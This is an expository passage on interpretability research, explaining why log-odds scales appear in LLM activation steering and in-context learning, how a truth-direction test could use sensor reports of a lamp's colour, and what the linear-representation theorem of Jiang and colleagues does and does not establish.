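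Evidence for a log-odds scale in larger models comes from steering. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of answers from a certain persona, such as a narcissist. They also pushed its activations towards or away from that persona. Their model of the result adds the two influences together:

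log-odds of the persona = prior log-odds + effect of the push + evidence from the examples

Each further example has less effect than the one before. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities on held-out data. But any push that steadily changes the difference between the scores for "Yes" and "No" will produce this pattern, because the final step converts that difference into probabilities with the logistic function. The result doesn't show that unsteered activations are ordered by belief along the direction, and it concerns a persona rather than the truth of a statement.

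Bigelow and colleagues' result affects how to interpret a sudden change in a model's answers. If a push raises the log-odds steadily from −10 to 10, the probability rises from 0.12 to 0.88 in the middle fifth of that range. The answers would appear to switch abruptly even though the log-odds changed gradually. A study that pushes statements along a truth direction in small steps should therefore plot log-odds as well as probabilities.

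The lamp example would make a good test for truth directions. An experimenter could fit a direction on well-known facts, freeze it, and project "The lamp is red" after zero, one, two and three reports. Changing only the sensor's stated accuracy would control for wording. A report of red from a sensor that is right 50 per cent of the time should leave the credence at 0.5, and one from a sensor right 20 per cent of the time should lower it to 0.2. Repeating a single report from the same sensor would separate the effect of evidence from that of repetition, since the credence should stay at 0.8 however often the text mentions that report.

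### The log-odds theorem

There is a theoretical reason to expect log-odds. Language models compute the probability of a next token y after a context x from the dot product of two vectors, f(x) for the context and g(y) for the token:

P(y given x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / (the sum of the same expression over all tokens)

The denominator cancels when we compare two tokens, so

log [P(king) / P(queen)] = f(x)·[g(king) − g(queen)]

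As f(x) moves along the difference between the two token vectors, the log-odds of "king" over "queen" rise in proportion.

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, use this to explain why a concept such as gender might have the same direction for every pair of words. Their theorem applies to contexts that leave the concept open, such as "The ruler of a kingdom is a". Suppose that in every such context, the log-odds of the male over the female word equal the same constant for every pair. Then for "king" and "queen" and for "man" and "woman",

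f(x)·[g(king) − g(queen)] = f(x)·[g(man) − g(woman)]

Since this holds for every open context, the two differences must be identical in all the directions that the vectors f(x) of those contexts span. They can still differ in other directions, which the theorem leaves out. (If the two genders are equally common, the constant is zero. The differences then vanish within that span, so the theorem gives them no direction at all.)

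The assumption that the log-odds are the same in every open context excludes partial evidence, which is the case that matters for graded confidence. For example, "The ruler, who had a beard, was a" makes "king" more likely than "queen" without settling the ruler's gender. The theorem covers only contexts that give no evidence about a concept, so it can't establish how a model encodes partial evidence for it. The theorem also concerns token vectors, whereas a truth direction is a direction in the activations for whole statements, usually in a middle layer. No pair of words marks the difference in truth between "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" the way "king" and "queen" mark a difference in gender.

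Jiang and colleagues consider their assumption too strict for real language, and offer a second explanation based on training. Some contexts settle a concept completely, so the model has to give one of the two words a probability near zero, which requires a very large dot product. In a simplified version, they prove that gradient descent, the usual training method, gradually makes the differences for all pairs of words point in the same direction. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between these differences was at least 0.97, even though the concepts were related at random and their log-odds didn't match.

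In this account, the strongest pressure towards a common direction comes from certainty, which can explain why opposite values of a concept end up at opposite ends of a line. When a context makes one value 70 per cent likely, the dot products need to differ only modestly, and the activation could produce that difference while also moving far in directions unrelated to the concept.
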